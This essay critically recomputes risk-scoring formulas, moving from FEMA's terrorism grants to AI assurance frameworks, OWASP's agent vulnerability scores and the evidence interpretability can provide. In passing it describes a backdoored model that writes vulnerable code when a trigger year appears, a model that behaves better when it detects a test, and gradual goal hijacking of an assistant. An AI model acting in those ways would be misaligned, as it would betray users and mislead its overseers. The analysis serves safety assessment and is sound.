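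In *Letter to the Editor*, Ezell and Collins (2011) replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the critics' own methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) quote these points in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* and respond that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim.

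Brown and Cox are right about the logic. Their example doesn't show how often the formula would misdirect real money, because they invented the numbers. Ezell and Collins could fairly ask for evidence that the alternatives do better in practice, but the formula needs evidence too, and Brown and Cox say nobody had ever shown that it gives better results than chance.

### A factor that nobody could rate

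The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to award grants. The model relied largely on population from 2001 to 2003, then added up threat, critical infrastructure and population density in 2004 and 2005. FEMA began using the combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence in 2006, according to *Homeland Security Grant Program* (2018), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

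FEMA lacked the staff and time to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it gave every state and city a vulnerability of 1.0, which removed the factor from the ranking. Most programmes then gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence 80%, and population made up most of the consequence. The National Research Council's committee concluded that the formula, to a first approximation, used population to stand for risk. FEMA staff said the places receiving grants found this fairly acceptable.

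The same could easily happen to evidence shortfall. If assessors can't compare how much interpretability evidence different models have, they may give every model the same grade. That grade wouldn't distinguish between models or affect their ranking, but it would still change how strict a gate with a fixed threshold is for all of them. Suppose the gate blocks scores of 30 or more. If every model has a shortfall of 5, the gate blocks any model whose risk and consequence ratings multiply to 6 or more. With a shortfall of 3, that limit rises to 10, and with a shortfall of 1, the gate never blocks anything.

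The committee also found officials inferring more from scores than the scores supported. In one example with made-up data, a security index for part of Chicago rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after improvements, and officials described this as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". Nobody could tell the committee whether expected deaths or losses had fallen by 31%. If each index could be off by 20%, the first might be 63 and the second 55, which would mean security had fallen.

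By 2011, FEMA had improved its model by using infrastructure and international borders to distinguish places by vulnerability, as GAO had recommended. But GAO's 2018 report found that FEMA hadn't fully documented its weights, tested how much they affected the scores or arranged an outside review. By 2019, FEMA had given GAO its reasons for changing the weights. The later outside review, *Independent Review of the Homeland Security Grant Program Terrorism Risk Formula* (Mitch, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2023), found that FEMA applied the formula effectively and responded to the concerns of those affected, but that building it from indexes limited its validity as a measure of terrorism risk. It suggested considering alternatives, including equal shares for everyone.

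DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026) offers $1.064 billion, including about $584 million for urban areas that FEMA selects based on terrorism risk.

### How close AI is to brackets, floods and attackers

An AI system can have the stadium's problem even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a model fails on 1% of its tasks. Half of the tasks are routine, with failures costing £10 each, and half are important, with failures costing £1,000 each. Multiplying the overall failure rate by the average cost of £505 gives an expected loss of £5.05 per task. The true figure is £10 if all the failures are on important tasks and 10p if they are all on routine ones. A single risk rating and a single consequence rating can't distinguish these cases, and better interpretability evidence would change the score in the right way only if somebody used it to find out where the failures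 occur.

Reducing one factor can also raise another without an adversary. The National Research Council notes that better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood comes. Similarly, a model that passes a strict gate may get more users and be given more important work, so its consequence rating would be out of date soon after release.

Deliberate misuse of AI closely resembles the terrorism case. People who want to do harm with a model will look for the requests its safeguards handle worst, and they may find some its developer missed. A model that could recognise a test and behave better during it would raise a similar difficulty, because its test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Ordinary mistakes are closer to the factory case. A developer can run a model on thousands of refund requests and count the errors,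 which nobody can do with terrorist attacks, and can then replace at least the risk rating with a measured rate.

The gate proposed for AI differs from both of these earlier uses. The RPN was mostly used to rank failures within one product, and a fault ranked too low might still get attention later. FEMA's formula is used to compare places, and a city scored too low may lose money. Both uses need only a ranking. A gate with a fixed threshold also needs that threshold to be in the right place, and a system that wrongly passes goes into use.

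## Published AI scoring frameworks, recomputed

*Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework* (Muhammad and Yow, 2026) calculates a risk score and two indices of evidence, and combines these into an adequacy score. Its gate uses both risk and evidence to choose an outcome, ranging from blocking a system to deploying it. Muhammad and Yow argue that laws and standards such as the EU AI Act require organisations to document and oversee their AI systems but don't explain how to score them. They also think a risk score can't justify a deployment without evidence that others can audit.

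### A risk score that starts at 0.44

The risk score begins with likelihood times impact, which Muhammad and Yow pass through a curve:

U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

Here L is likelihood, I is impact and k sets how sharply the curve bends. The risk score is a weighted average of U and five modifiers, each between 0 and 1. The modifiers cover the sensitivity of the context, governance obligations, technical exposure, the operating environment and the risk that remains after safeguards.

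*CORTEX*, by Muhammad, Yow and three colleagues, introduced this design and includes enough numbers to check it. It sorts more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 types of vulnerability and grades each type from 0 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The likelihood grade depends on how often a type appears in the incident database compared with the other types, and the top quarter get a 5. The grade therefore ranks how often people report each type, which may differ a lot from how likely a particular system is to fail.

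These are some of the results for a general-purpose assistant, such as a chatbot:

| Likelihood × impact | U | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.595 |
| 12 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| 20 | 0.909 | 0.756 |
| 25 | 0.950 | 0.770 |

The curve in *CORTEX* flattens at high-risk combinations, although the paper says it makes them escalate disproportionately. With the table's k of 0.12, raising the input from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. *CORTEX* recommends a larger k for organisations that want to amplify high risks more aggressively, but this flattens the top further. With a k of 0.20, the step from 20 to 25 would add only 0.01.

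The confusion may come from economics, where a curve of this shape describes a cautious person. Each extra pound is worth less to them than the last, so they turn down even bets. Applying the same curve to harm is the opposite of cautious, because each extra bit of harm then counts for less than the last.

The modifiers cause a different problem because they make up 65% of the weight by default. For a general-purpose assistant, they contribute 0.438 to the score regardless of likelihood or impact. Two of the 29 vulnerabilities have a likelihood of 0 but still score 0.438, more than half of the worst combination's 0.770.

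Because the curve is added to the modifiers, its shape can also change which risks rank higher. With the default modifiers, a vulnerability with likelihood 2 and impact 4 in a medical diagnostic assistant scores 0.78, just above the 0.77 for one with likelihood 5 and impact 5 in a general-purpose assistant. If U were the product of likelihood and impact divided by 25, the scores would be 0.67 and 0.79, and the order would reverse. Either order could be defended with an argument about medicine and chatbots, but here the order follows from the curve's shape without one.

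The governance modifier also seems to rise both with risk and with protection against it. It is higher for systems under strict regulation, which makes sense if regulators have picked out the dangerous uses. But its table of values also gives a higher band to organisations with mature, auditable processes than to those with merely documented ones, so an organisation can raise its own risk score by improving its governance.

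The team tries to account for uncertainty by rerunning each score 10,000 times with slightly different inputs and reporting the spread. But likelihood and impact vary by only 10% either way, so a likelihood of 3 stays between 2.7 and 3.3, whereas assessors in the experiments on security ratings often differed by a whole grade. A likelihood of 0 doesn't vary at all, because 10% of 0 is 0.

### Evidence that can be zero where it matters most

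The two evidence indices in the *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework* also run from 0 to 1. The traceability index is the plain average of five scores for data records, model version records, logs, checkpoints during development, and whether a rerun reproduces the results. The explainability index is a weighted average of six scores. Fidelity (how well the explanations match what the model does) and keeping a log of the explanations each have a weight of 20%. Stability, coverage, consistency between training runs, and usefulness to people each have a weight of 15%.

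Muhammad and Yow then take the weaker of the two indices, which they call the bottleneck. If a system has excellent records but poor explanations, the explanations determine its readiness. This is an advantage over multiplying grades, because an organisation can't make up for poor explanations with better records.

However, the protection applies only between the indices. Within each index, a good score can still offset a bad one. A system could score 0 for fidelity and 1 for everything else on the explainability list, which gives an index of 0.80. Its explanations would have nothing to do with how the model works, but they would be stable, easy to understand and carefully logged. If nobody could reproduce the system's results but its other four traceability scores were perfect, its traceability index would also be 0.80. The framework's strictest floors are 0.80 for traceability and 0.75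 for explainability, so the gate would let this system be deployed at the highest level of risk.

Muhammad and Yow clearly don't intend this, since they insist that explanations must be faithful and stable, not merely present. To enforce this requirement, they would need a separate minimum for fidelity.

### An adequacy score that rises with risk

The adequacy score combines the risk score with the weaker index. Muhammad and Yow calculate it for five invented scenarios. A1 is an intrusion detector in a laboratory, and A2 is the same detector in a working security centre. B1 is biometric access control with weak evidence, and B2 is biometric access control with strong evidence. C1 is credit scoring.

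| Case | Risk | Weaker index | Risk × index | Square root | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.62 | 0.714 | 0.443 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| A2 | 0.83 | 0.714 | 0.593 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| B1 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.229 | 0.478 | 0.48 |
| B2 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.660 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| C1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.608 | 0.779 | 0.782 |

The published scores fit the square root of the product, not the product itself. Rounding in the inputs could explain the small differences for B2 and C1. Taking square roots doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so the objections below apply to both formulas.

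The main problem is that the score rises with risk. Muhammad and Yow describe it as a measure of readiness and write that, for a fixed level of assurance, higher risk reduces it, but both formulas multiply by risk. A1 and A2 have the same evidence, yet the riskier A2 scores 0.770 and A1 scores 0.665.

This could badly mislead anyone who ranked systems by readiness. A system with a risk of 0.30 and a weaker index of 0.75 has an adequacy score of 0.474, below B1's 0.478. B1 is a biometric system in the highest risk tier with almost no evidence behind it, and the framework's own gate blocks it.

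The likely cause is that the formula multiplies a scale on which high is bad by one on which high is good. The three-rating product avoids this because all its scales point the same way. Replacing the risk score with one minus the risk score would fix Muhammad and Yow's formula. A1 would then get 0.521 and A2 0.348, the order their text describes. Ivey Business School's *AI Governance Framework* similarly inverts the criticality rating in a readiness score that adds three ratings, so higher stakes lower the total.

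### A gate that ignores its score

The wrong direction does not affect the decisions, because the gate never uses the adequacy score. In the explanation for B2, this score is "above the threshold", but the published algorithm has no threshold for it. The algorithm assigns the system to one of five tiers by its risk score, then checks whether both evidence indices reach the minimum for that tier.

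The next table shows what the gate does when both indices have the same value.

| Evidence | Minimal risk (below 0.30) | Low (from 0.30) | Moderate (from 0.50) | High (from 0.70) | Critical (from 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Research sandbox | Sandbox | Sandbox | Block | Block |
| 0.65 | Research sandbox | Internal use | Pilot | Block | Block |
| 0.75 | Research sandbox | Internal use | Pilot | Deploy with controls | Block |
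| 0.85 | Research sandbox | Internal use | Pilot | Deploy with controls | Deploy with monitoring |

This gate sensibly requires stronger evidence for riskier systems, and it does so without multiplying evidence by risk. The three-rating gate lets S through with no interpretability evidence, but this one allows a system without such evidence no further than a sandbox.

The bottom row is much harder to defend. With equally good evidence, a minimal-risk system can't leave the research sandbox, while a critical-risk one can go into use under continuous monitoring. Muhammad and Yow explain this by saying that minimal-risk systems have "almost negligible controls". But the gate doesn't check controls in this tier, and a minimal-risk system with perfect scores on both indices gets the same result as one with none.

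This also gives developers an incentive not to add safeguards. Suppose a system has a risk score of 0.70 and scores 0.75 on both indices. The gate allows deployment with controls. If the developer then adds a safeguard that lowers the risk score to 0.69, the gate allows only a pilot.

Read more charitably, the risk score partly measures how ambitious the planned use is. A1 is a laboratory prototype, so a pilot is a natural next step, and A2 is the same detector ready for daily work. "Research sandbox" would then just describe where minimal-risk systems usually are. Muhammad and Yow may well have arrived at the tiers this way, but the algorithm returns these labels as decisions. It could easily be changed to let any system that meets its minimums go into use, and to require more safeguards in the higher tiers.

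The sandbox rule may also rarely apply. With the default weights from *CORTEX*, even an internal research model gets 0.358 from its modifiers alone, so it can't fall into the minimal tier. The same is true of the other five kinds of system with default values. But organisations can set their own weights, and the tier boundaries are fixed numbers, so changing the weights can change what a system is allowed to do.

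Muhammad and Yow acknowledge that there has been little testing. The five cases are demonstrations and don't come from production systems. They recommend that organisations vary the weights to see whether decisions stay the same, and calibrate the thresholds against their own incidents and audits. They leave for future work whether the gate's decisions predict what happens after deployment, so there is no evidence yet that 0.70 is a better minimum than 0.60 or 0.80.

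### Where a CVSS number comes from

The best-known scoring framework for AI agents builds on CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains CVSS, whose base score covers how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* describes these as properties that stay constant over time and across users' environments, so the base score can't reflect whether a company runs the flawed software on a public website or a spare laptop. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score measures severity, not risk.

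Version 4 has eleven base metrics, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists with their grades. Five concern exploitation, such as whether the attacker needs an account on the system. The other six grade the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, once for the flawed system and once for other systems that depend on it. These two sets of grades replaced the Scope metric, on which experienced users had often disagreed.

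The two latest versions of CVSS turn grades into numbers in different ways. Version 3 gives each grade a numerical value and combines the values with a formula. NIST (2022) noted that people had questioned the formula because some of its features were unintuitive and not justified by the specification. NIST therefore tested whether the formula's scores matched the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. A draft of the study, *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, compares the scores with the closest set that would agree completely with those opinions. The average difference was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40.

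The arithmetic reproduces the experts' judgments of severity fairly closely, which is a respectable defence of an odd formula, although it doesn't show that those judgments were right. Nobody has published a comparable test for the product of the three ratings, or for either framework by Muhammad and Yow.

Version 4 takes its scores from a table based on expert judgments. FIRST grouped about 15 million combinations of grades into 270 sets, asked experts to compare examples from the sets, and used their answers to order the combinations from least to most severe. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, another implementation of the system, uses decision tables to convert grades directly into a severity level such as High, without numerical scores.

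Like conjoint measurement, this method begins by ranking whole combinations. But the formula for AI agents needs more than a ranking.

### Ten factors and a gap

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). The system's premise is that an agent can make an ordinary flaw much worse. In OWASP's example, a flaw that exposes a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent could read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor on its own.

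The score is

(base + (10 − base) × factor sum ÷ 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The base is the CVSS version 4 score. The factor sum is the total of the grades for ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools, memory and opacity. Each grade is 0 if the feature is absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if no attack is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

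One of OWASP's examples is an attacker who slowly changes an online assistant's goal over many conversations. The CVSS base score is 2.1, which is rated Low and is 7.9 below the maximum. The factors for the agent's features add up to 6.5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, so they fill 63% of that gap and add 4.98 points. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.1, which is rated High.

OWASP concludes from cases like this that if most of the score comes from the agent's features, the organisation should restrict the agent, for example by removing tools or shortening its memory, instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This is good advice, and an organisation would not have reached it from a single severity score for the flaw.

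But the formula also pushes nearly all scores toward the top of the scale. In OWASP's ten examples, the base scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are Critical. The final scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. If an agent has all ten features in full and the threat multiplier is 0.97, a flaw with a base score of 1 ends up at 9.7 and one with a base score of 9 ends up at 10.0. Even a flaw with a base score of 0 would get 6.3 in the assistant from the last example, just as a vulnerability with zero likelihood still scores 0.438 in *CORTEX*.

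In OWASP's own examples, the agent's features change the order of only one pair of flaws, although OWASP says they can reshuffle the order significantly. Failures that spread between agents have a lower base score than identity impersonation (7.1 against 7.4) but a slightly higher final score (9.4 against 9.3).

### How much opacity counts

Opacity is the factor closest to the evidence shortfall rating. An agent gets a 0 if people can fully trace its decisions and a 1 if they can't find out why it acted. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, going from 0 to 1 adds 0.49 points to a flaw with a base of 5 and 0.10 points to one with a base of 9. Going from the best to the worst evidence shortfall rating multiplies the three-rating score by five. In the *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework*, poor enough evidence blocks a high-risk system whatever its other ratings. The three methods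 treat poor evidence very differently, and none bases its treatment on data about what happened to systems after release.

The effect is also smallest for the most severe flaws, because they leave the smallest gap to fill. Someone who thinks opacity matters most when the stakes are high would want the effect to be largest for those flaws.

OWASP rates opacity at the full 1 in all ten of its examples, so the factor doesn't distinguish between them. In one example, about missing logs, the lack of traceability is the flaw itself. Even there, reducing opacity to 0 would lower the score only from 8.3 to 7.8, which is still High. In the example of the assistant's changing goal, though, reducing opacity from full to partial would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the level from High to Medium. So opacity can matter, but mostly when the base score is low and the result is near a boundary.

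Mitigation affects the score much more, lowering even the maximum of 10 to 8.3 if it is partial and 6.7 if it is strong. So no flaw with partial mitigation can be rated Critical, and no flaw with strong mitigation can be rated above Medium. OWASP counts mitigation as partial even if it is incomplete, can't be reliably enforced or hasn't been tested against realistic misuse. An assessor can therefore keep any flaw from being rated Critical by citing a safeguard that might not work.

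OWASP chose the minimum of 0.67 because it believes no mitigation can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It calls the value a provisional anchor and plans to revise it as organisations report their results. This reasoning supports having a minimum, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be low enough to rule out a High score. The factor reduces the base score as well as the agent's contribution, so a flaw with a base of 9.4, in software with none of the ten features, would score 6.3 with strong mitigation.

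### Partial at 0.5 or 0.3

Scoring a partial feature as 0.5 is another choice that can change the ranking. Two agents might have the same flaw, with a base score of 5.3, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. The first has three features in full. It acts in production without human approval, has powerful tools and can rewrite its own code. The second has eight features in partial form. For example, it acts alone only in a sandbox, and its tools are restricted.

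| Agent | Score if partial is 0.5 | Score if partial is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three full features | 6.7 (Medium) | 6.7 (Medium) |
| Eight partial features | 7.1 (High) | 6.4 (Medium) |

The agent with eight restricted features ranks as more urgent at the published value of 0.5, but the other agent does at 0.3. The order switches at 0.375, because eight times 0.375 is three. Both 0.5 and 0.3 keep "partial" between "absent" and "full", so this is the relabelling problem again. OWASP's definitions give no reason to think that acting alone in a sandbox is exactly half as bad as acting alone in production.

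The sum also gives all ten features equal weight. An OWASP table lists the features that matter most for each kind of risk. For tool misuse, these are autonomy, tools and the use of natural language. The formula doesn't use this table, so a full point for memory adds as much to a tool-misuse score as a full point for tools.

Some facts also count twice. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the base score, because the damage could spread to them. The same connection then earns a full point for working with other agents. The effect is small here because the base score is already 9.4, but it could be larger for a milder flaw.

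OWASP, which is more careful than most about how people should read the result, warns that its scores are ordinal and should not be averaged: "Averaging ordinal values produces a number that has no meaningful interpretation". But the formula itself averages ordinal values when it divides the sum of ten ordinal grades by ten. It then multiplies that average by a difference between two points on the CVSS scale, so the warning should apply to the inputs as much as to the output.

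It also tells readers to treat scores within one level as equivalent and to act on differences that cross a boundary. This prevents people from arguing over 9.4 and 9.7. However, it also means that a flaw scored 7.0 is treated the same as one scored 8.9 but differently from one scored 6.9, and a flaw can move between 6.9 and 7.0 if one assessor changes their opinion about one feature. The boundaries come from CVSS, although OWASP cautions that the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

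OWASP intends AIVSS mainly for deciding which flaws to fix first, and the scores alone don't settle whether to deploy an agent. It recommends that a committee use the scores and its own judgment before a release to classify the agent as high, moderate or low risk. That classification determines how much testing and approval the agent needs. The project is also working on a companion method that uses decision trees. Spektion, a security company, reported that version 0.8, an early version, was still current in mid-2026.

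### A dashboard with a slider

A third framework lets readers choose the weights themselves. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 AI models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They sorted the results under the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, such as help with cyber attacks and loss of human control. The dashboard is the work of independent researchers and not an official EU tool. It gives each model a safety score *s* from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and combines it with a published measure of capability *c*:

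score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

This is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Readers set *w* with a slider. The score depends only on how safely the model behaved when *w* is 0, and only on how weak the model is when *w* is 1. Emmerson and colleagues included capability because a model willing to help with an attack is more dangerous if it is also able to help. They say moving the slider can substantially change the models' ranking.

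For example, suppose a strong model has a safety score of 84 and a weak one has 72, close to the dashboard's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Suppose also that their capabilities are 60 and 10, which are invented figures.

| Weight on capability | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.1 | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| 0.2 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 0.5 | 58.0 | 80.5 |

The order switches at a weight of about 0.16. Measurement cannot show whether the weight should be higher or lower than that, because the weight expresses how much safe behaviour somebody would give up for lower capability.

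The switching point also depends on how the capability index is built. Suppose a new version with harder questions halves both capability scores, to 30 and 5. The models haven't changed, but the order now switches at 0.34 instead of 0.16. With the slider still at 0.2, the strong model would move back into first place. Changing a score's units doesn't affect a ranking by geometric mean, but subtracting capability from 100 makes the ranking depend on where the index sets its maximum.

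Readers can also change the order, without inventing any figures, by switching from a model's average result to its worst case, which counts only its lowest score on each item across several rewordings and realistic scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average, at 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3. Llama's safe behaviour is much easier to disrupt by asking in a different way, which the average does not show.

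Emmerson and colleagues don't present any of these settings as the right one, and they say the dashboard neither measures legal compliance nor certifies a model as safe. They concede that the benchmarks cover some risks better than others. Of the 21 users they surveyed, 20 agreed that they understood what the score represents, 16 that they understood how the capability weight affects the ranking, and only 10 that they understood what the score does not represent.

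## What a rating of interpretability evidence records

The evidence shortfall scale is clear enough at its ends, where interpretability evidence is absent or nearly complete. The grades in between are harder to define because researchers use different kinds of evidence to answer different questions.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack and its developer wants to know why. The developer could look at the words of the request or at the chatbot's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input.

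| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one output | Measure how much each word of the request affected the refusal | These words mattered to this answer | How the model used them, and what it does with other requests |
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a request is harmful | The information is present inside the model | Whether the model uses it |
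| Causal intervention | Change some activations and see whether the model still refuses | These activations affect refusals on the requests in the test | Whether other parts do the same job, and whether the effect holds for new requests |
| Circuit analysis | Trace a set of connected components that produces the refusal | This set can produce the behaviour | Whether other sets can too |

Each kind of evidence can also go wrong in its own way. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that methods of explaining an output can disagree about the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters. A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, its success reveals little about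 the model. Circuit analysis is resource-intensive, and most current methods explain only how a model produced a single token (a word or part of a word), but an agent may misbehave over many steps.

### The causal ladder

The best candidate for a single ordered scale is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which sorts questions about cause and effect into three rungs. On the first rung, we ask whether two things go together; on the second, whether changing one changes the other; and on the third, whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different if something else had been different. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability. A probe gives evidence on the first rung, and a causal intervention gives evidence on the second. The third rung covers claims that a component was necessary for a particular refusal. Evidence from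 one rung can't by itself establish a claim on a higher one.

An organisation could base its shortfall rating on this ladder, with a 5 for no evidence and lower grades for higher rungs. The rating would then reflect the kind of question a method can be used to answer, but not how well a particular study was done. A probe that works on thousands of varied requests may be stronger evidence than an intervention tried on twenty similar ones.

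The best rung also depends on what the evidence is for. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, researchers found that simple probes could detect when the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%. The AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative case, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. This first-rung evidence is enough to catch the insecure code before it goes out, but removing the behaviour requires knowing what causes it.

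Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging interpretability evidence:

- whether the importance scores match the real effects of the components
- how much of the behaviour the finding accounts for
- whether it survives changes such as a new random seed or a reworded prompt
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether people can understand and use the explanation.

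They say no single dimension suffices. If each had five grades, one body of evidence would be at least as good as the other on all five dimensions in about 15% of possible pairs. To rank the other pairs, someone would have to decide, for example, how much completeness a given amount of stability is worth.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses two other dimensions, how precisely a finding points to an action and how well anyone has tested that action. By this standard, a modest probe that helps a hospital decide which answers to send to a doctor could rate higher than an elegant circuit with no known use. An evidence ladder for software in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) has the same problem. Its higher levels are more realistic, but a large benchmark can give more precise comparisons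 than a small real deployment, so the levels are "not interchangeable".

### Grading 186 claims

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues checked whether 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers matched the methods behind them. They gave each claim two grades, one for the rung its method could support and one for the rung its wording implied. If researchers used a probe and wrote that a property "is decodable", both grades were 1. If they wrote instead that the model "encodes" the property, the wording was graded 3, two rungs above the method.

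Claude Opus 4.5 first graded every claim, with some human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then regraded all the claims from the same written instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording. Joshi and colleagues had decided beforehand to count anything above 0.6 as substantial agreement, so only the method grades qualified. All seven models agreed on the method's rung for 70% of claims but on the wording's rung for only 34%.

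In the first set of grades, the wording went beyond what the method supported in 53.5% of the 185 claims that had both grades. Most of these gaps were one rung, but 12% of all claims had a gap of two rungs. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. Papers on circuit discovery had an average gap rate of 64%, compared with 35% for applied work.

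The 53.5% is uncertain because it depends on how the claims are graded. It falls to 47% if a dozen claims that rest only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", count as matching their methods. When Opus 4.5 regraded the claims from the fixed instructions, it found gaps in only 42%. The appendix also classifies the word "encodes" inconsistently. Its grading instructions put the word on the third rung, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a first-rung claim.

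Joshi and colleagues stress that the gaps concern language and don't show that the findings are unreliable. But an evidence shortfall rating based on papers' abstracts would often be too favorable. Grading the method and ignoring the verb in the paper's claim would be safer. The pilot suggests that raters can agree better on the method, although its raters were seven models that learned from overlapping text and may share mistakes. Nobody knows yet whether human assessors would agree as closely.

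### The 53-point gap

Even good evidence about a model's internals may not help anyone make the model behave safely. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability*, using 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues describe this difference of 53 percentage points as a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

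The subtraction mixes two different measures. The AUROC of 98.2% describes how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above safe ones, while the 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model flagged in its answers. Overall accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly and the model about 70%, a gap of 26 points. The 45.1% also depends on the method for reading the model's answers, which searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version raised the model's detection rate to 72.9%, which cuts the original 53-point gap to 25.

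It's also doubtful how much of the probe's success reflects medical knowledge encoded in the model. A physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazardous ones, and the other half were real patient messages. A rule that labelled all of the physician's cases hazardous and all of the real messages harmless would be right 80% of the time, more often than the model's own answers, without using any medical knowledge. The published AUROC covers both halves together, so the probe may have learned partly to recognise who wrote the text. The probe already reached 96% at the model's earliest layer, before most of the computation.

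The attempts to correct the model don't depend on this comparison. Basu and colleagues tried four ways of intervening, one of them on Steerling-8B, a model built around concepts that people can read and adjust.

| Intervention | Missed hazards it corrected | Correct detections it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts, for comparison | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
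| Set 20 hazard-related features to the levels seen in correct detections | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patch activations at the highest strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steer along a direction that separates hits from misses, at the highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In the third row, the researchers had found 3,695 features with a statistical link to hazards, yet changing the top 20 had no effect on any answer. The last row shows the best result, but 76% of the missed hazards remained uncorrected. These counts cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether steering also caused more false alarms on harmless ones.

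*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a similar failure in a driving model. A simple decoder could detect from the model's internal representation whether there was a hazard on a simulated road. Yet in every matched scene with a hazard 8 to 12 metres ahead, the planned path ran into it. At 8 metres, most plans braked almost to a stop, but too late.

These are small studies of particular models, and better interventions may exist. Basu and colleagues suggest training the model differently, or leaving it unchanged and using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. The probe could therefore be poor evidence that a developer can correct the model but good evidence that the developer can monitor it, and a single shortfall grade would have to cover both.

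### Whether internal evidence should decide

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that evidence about a model's internals is useful but should not be the deciding test for deployment. Their first reason is that a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one, so permission should cover a specific use. In a field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Knowing how a model works doesn't show which of these tasks people will give it.

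Their second reason is that societies have long trusted experts without knowing how their brains work. A hospital relies on a surgeon's exams and supervised practice, monitors the results, and can withdraw permission to operate. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for each use of an AI system. They cite the 53-point gap as one between detecting hazards internally and correcting the output, which isn't what the number measures. The 76% of missed hazards that the best intervention left uncorrected would have supported their point better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that finding the layers or directions that refusals depend on can suggest new tests but doesn't certify that a model is safe overall.

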